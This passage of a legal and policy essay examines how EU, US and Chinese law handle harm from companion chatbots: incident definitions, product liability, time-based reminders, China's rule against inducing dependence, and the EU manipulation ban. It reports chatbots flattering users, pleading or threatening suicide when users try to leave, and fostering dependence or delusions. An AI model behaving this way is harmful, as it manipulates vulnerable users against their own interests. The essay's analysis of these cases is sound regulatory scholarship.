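The EU AI Act doesn't define "incident" or "malfunctioning", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the Act's terms as vague. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as a function that doesn't perform as intended, or a failure to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The provider's plans and documents therefore largely determine whether something has gone wrong,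 and harm determines whether it is serious enough to report.

These definitions may not cover harm from an AI system that works as planned. Suppose a companion app is designed to plead with users to stay, and one of them becomes seriously ill as a result. The harm could qualify, because the Commission includes serious psychological illness that keeps a person from significant life activities. But the app did what it was designed to do, so on a literal reading there was no incident or malfunction.

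The definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, would cover this case. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. The word "use" covers an app that works as planned. This standard is evaluative because it requires harm but not a fault.

The European reporting duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which leaves out many chatbots. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It will probably be some time before anyone can judge how well the definition works.

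The Act does protect the evidence investigators need. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. If a company retrained a faulty model and kept no copy, nobody could reproduce the fault or compare the model with an earlier version.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour, such as fabricated information and misleading advice, and scenarios in which nobody can control an AI system. The report places loneliness among users of companion apps and the loss of critical thinking under systemic risks. This makes sense for a survey, because a chatbot can make people lonelier while doing everything its makers wanted. But some cases, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, belong in both groups.

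### Two kinds of defect

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in product liability, the law on compensation for harm from defective products. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California distinguished two kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what the manufacturer intended or from other apparently identical units. It has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

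Suppose a factory makes 1,000 ladders and one has a cracked rung. A court can identify the manufacturing defect by comparing that ladder with the drawings or with the other 999. If all 1,000 ladders have feet so narrow that they tip over, comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem, so the court has to decide how stable a ladder ought to be and whether wider feet would have been worth the cost.

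Chatbots are usually more like the second batch of ladders. If a model tends to flatter users, every copy does, so a court would have to judge the design. A single dangerous reply is harder to classify. It may differ from 9,999 other replies to the same question, as the cracked ladder differs from the rest, but the same weights produced it by chance. It seems more sensible to ask whether the company should have sold a system that gives such a reply once in every 10,000 responses.

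Courts have also refused to treat common practice as proof that something is safe enough. In 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply one. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The case was about ships rather than defective products, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots, so flattery wouldn't be acceptable just because every company sold a flattering model.

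A test based on consumers' expectations could still turn into a statistical one. If people come to expect chatbots to invent facts, an invented fact is no worse than they expected. European law guards against this by basing the test on the safety a person is *entitled* to expect. Someone whose previous cars were unreliable may expect the next one to break down, but is still entitled to brakes that work.

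The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps this test and adds that a product is defective if it lacks the safety required by law. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update, and for medically recognised damage to psychological health.

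The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, if a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. This presumption would help someone whose robot lawnmower drove into a pond more than someone whose chatbot slowly encouraged a delusion, because each of the chatbot's replies may have looked like a normal friendly answer.

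Such a claimant might benefit more from *Boston Scientific* (2015), a ruling on pacemakers. The EU's Court of Justice held that if pacemakers in a production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the defect. A patient can't reasonably wait for their pacemaker to fail. Copies of a language model are far more alike than pacemakers are, so proof that a model tends to encourage delusions could help many claimants. Each would still have to show that the model caused their own harm.

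American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

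That distinction will be hard to apply. If a chatbot threatens suicide when a user tries to leave, the chatbot wrote the threat, but the company's choices about training and testing may be the reason it writes such threats.

### Reminders after two or three hours

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), from the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in American states this year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. New York and California had already acted in 2025, and both chose a reminder after three hours of use, while China chose two.

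| Law | Time trigger | Who gets the reminder | Rule on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | At the start, though no more than once a day, then at least every three hours of continuing use | All users of AI companions | None |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | At least every three hours of continuing use | Users the operator knows are minors | None |
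| China's measures, in force since July 2026 | Every two consecutive hours | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction, and perhaps others | Providers must not induce emotional dependence or addiction |

New York's reminder tells users that they aren't communicating with a human. California's also tells them to take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. For a person in immediate danger, that procedure probably matters more than the reminder.

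The time triggers are easy to enforce, because a company's records show when a session began and whether a reminder appeared. In New York the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

But the triggers are poorly targeted. Like any count of hours, they pick out Ruth and miss Daniel. They also miss someone who opens an app forty times a day for ten minutes each time, a total of six hours and forty minutes, because no single session reaches the limit. Such users may be the ones to worry about, since frequent use distinguished self-described dependent users from others in the study by Milton and colleagues.

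The message may not help much either. The woman whose companion recommended a Hunan restaurant already knew that the companion had never been on a business trip. A reminder could still help a child or a confused user, and a suggestion to take a break might interrupt a conversation that was becoming stranger. Lawmakers chose these intervals without good evidence that they work. JCOTS finds little scientific support so far for general causal claims about which design features harm users, though it recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm.

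An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent companion chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique also used in slot machines. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

### China's rule against inducing dependence

China's measures explicitly address dependence. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 forbids excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It also forbids using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' interests. Other articles forbid companies from designing a service to replace real social interaction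 and require them to let users leave without trying to keep them talking.

These criteria are normative, and they come much closer to what worries people about companion apps. The companion that made Clara see her friends as a burden would probably break Article 8, but Arthur's might not if his friends had stopped calling before he started using it.

Induced dependence is hard to prove because a regulator has to establish that the user is dependent and that the product, not just grief or a move to a new city, helped cause it. It is also unclear whether the article requires catering, dependence and damaged relationships together, or only one of them. If it requires all three, a company could make a man with no friends dependent on its product without breaking the rule, because he has no relationships to damage. If one is enough, a regulator could object to a companion that comforts him well.

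It is similarly unclear who the two-hour reminder applies to. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties that apply when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. If it applies only to those users, the company has to make the difficult judgement about dependence before it starts timing the two hours. If it applies to everyone, it has the same weakness as New York's rule.

The measures exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as work assistants and tools that answer factual questions. They might not cover Daniel if he uses a general assistant to decide whether to change jobs. JCOTS rejects this kind of distinction because people also turn to general chatbots for comfort, and because the risks come from the technology and its design rather than how a company markets it.

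Chinese scholars have also criticised the rules. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules need better definitions and identify vulnerable people by a single criterion. The special protections are for children and the elderly, so Tom, who lost his job over his chatbot use, gets none of them if he is 35. Dong and Wang would also consider a person's mental state. That would protect Tom better, but a company would first have to find out what his is, and he may not want it to.

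Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft of China's measures with the laws in New York and California. Xin describes the American approach as letting users decide what kind of relationship they want and intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product's design. This difference explains why only China has a rule on dependence. A drawback of such a rule is that a government that decides which relationships a product may replace also has to decide which relationships are good for people. The same Article 8 forbids content that violates "socialist core values".

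Fines under the measures are small, up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would matter far more to a large company. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the rules approached. This suggests the rules can change what companies offer, but it isn't evidence that users are better off, and some people may have lost a companion they valued.

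### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act bans some forms of manipulation without mentioning dependence. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

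Much of this wording comes from a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission's February 2025 guidelines use to interpret the ban. The directive judges many practices by their effect on the average consumer, but its preamble states that this "is not a statistical test". Judges have to decide how a reasonably well-informed and observant person would typically react, and they can do so without a survey.

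The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which works openly and leaves people free to decide. They also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, and that the ban can apply because of a technique's effect. This matters for companion apps that plead with users who want to leave, since nobody may have planned that behavior.

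Under the ban, the baseline is the decision the person would have made without the technique. The young woman with the companion app had stated her decision to delete it before its farewell made her hesitate, so we have unusually good evidence of what she would otherwise have done. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and a few more weeks with an app may not be enough. In most cases there is no earlier decision to compare with. A randomised test of the app's pleading could supply the baseline, but the company that ran it would be producing evidence against itself.

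The ban also misses some users whom other standards would identify. Daniel, for example, relies on his chatbot too much by the standard of autonomy, but nobody has manipulated him.

Regulators do not appear to have announced any fines for companion chatbots under this ban yet. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, but under privacy law. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no effective check on users' ages. It is much easier to establish whether an app checks ages than whether it has impaired someone's judgement.

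### Why combine a number with a broad standard?

Traffic law has the same combination. A speed limit is easy to enforce, even though it catches some people driving safely on an empty road. A separate offence of dangerous driving covers drivers the limit misses, such as someone who stays under it while reading a newspaper, but it takes more evidence to prove.

The comparison with speed limits supports time limits less than it may seem to, because speed makes a crash more severe for every driver, while an extra hour with a chatbot may be good for one person and bad for another. A time trigger is therefore defensible when it leads only to a brief reminder, which takes Ruth a few seconds to read. It would be much harder to defend as a limit on use or as evidence that she has a problem.

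Numerical thresholds work better for deciding who has to look for harm. Under China's measures, a provider must submit a safety assessment when its service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This makes the company examine the service once many people could be affected, without implying that a popular service is harmful. The assessment can then consider evidence that usage time alone would not reveal.

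Lawmakers can also regulate a behaviour that is easy to count and closely tied to the harm. JCOTS recommends regulating design features rather than content, and lists weak ways of ending a conversation among the features associated with emotional risks. China's rule against obstructing a user's exit is a good example. An inspector could say goodbye to an AI companion 1,000 times, in different moods and after conversations of different lengths, and count how often it pleads, threatens or asks another question. The inspector wouldn't have to diagnose anyone, and a company that failed the test would know what to change.
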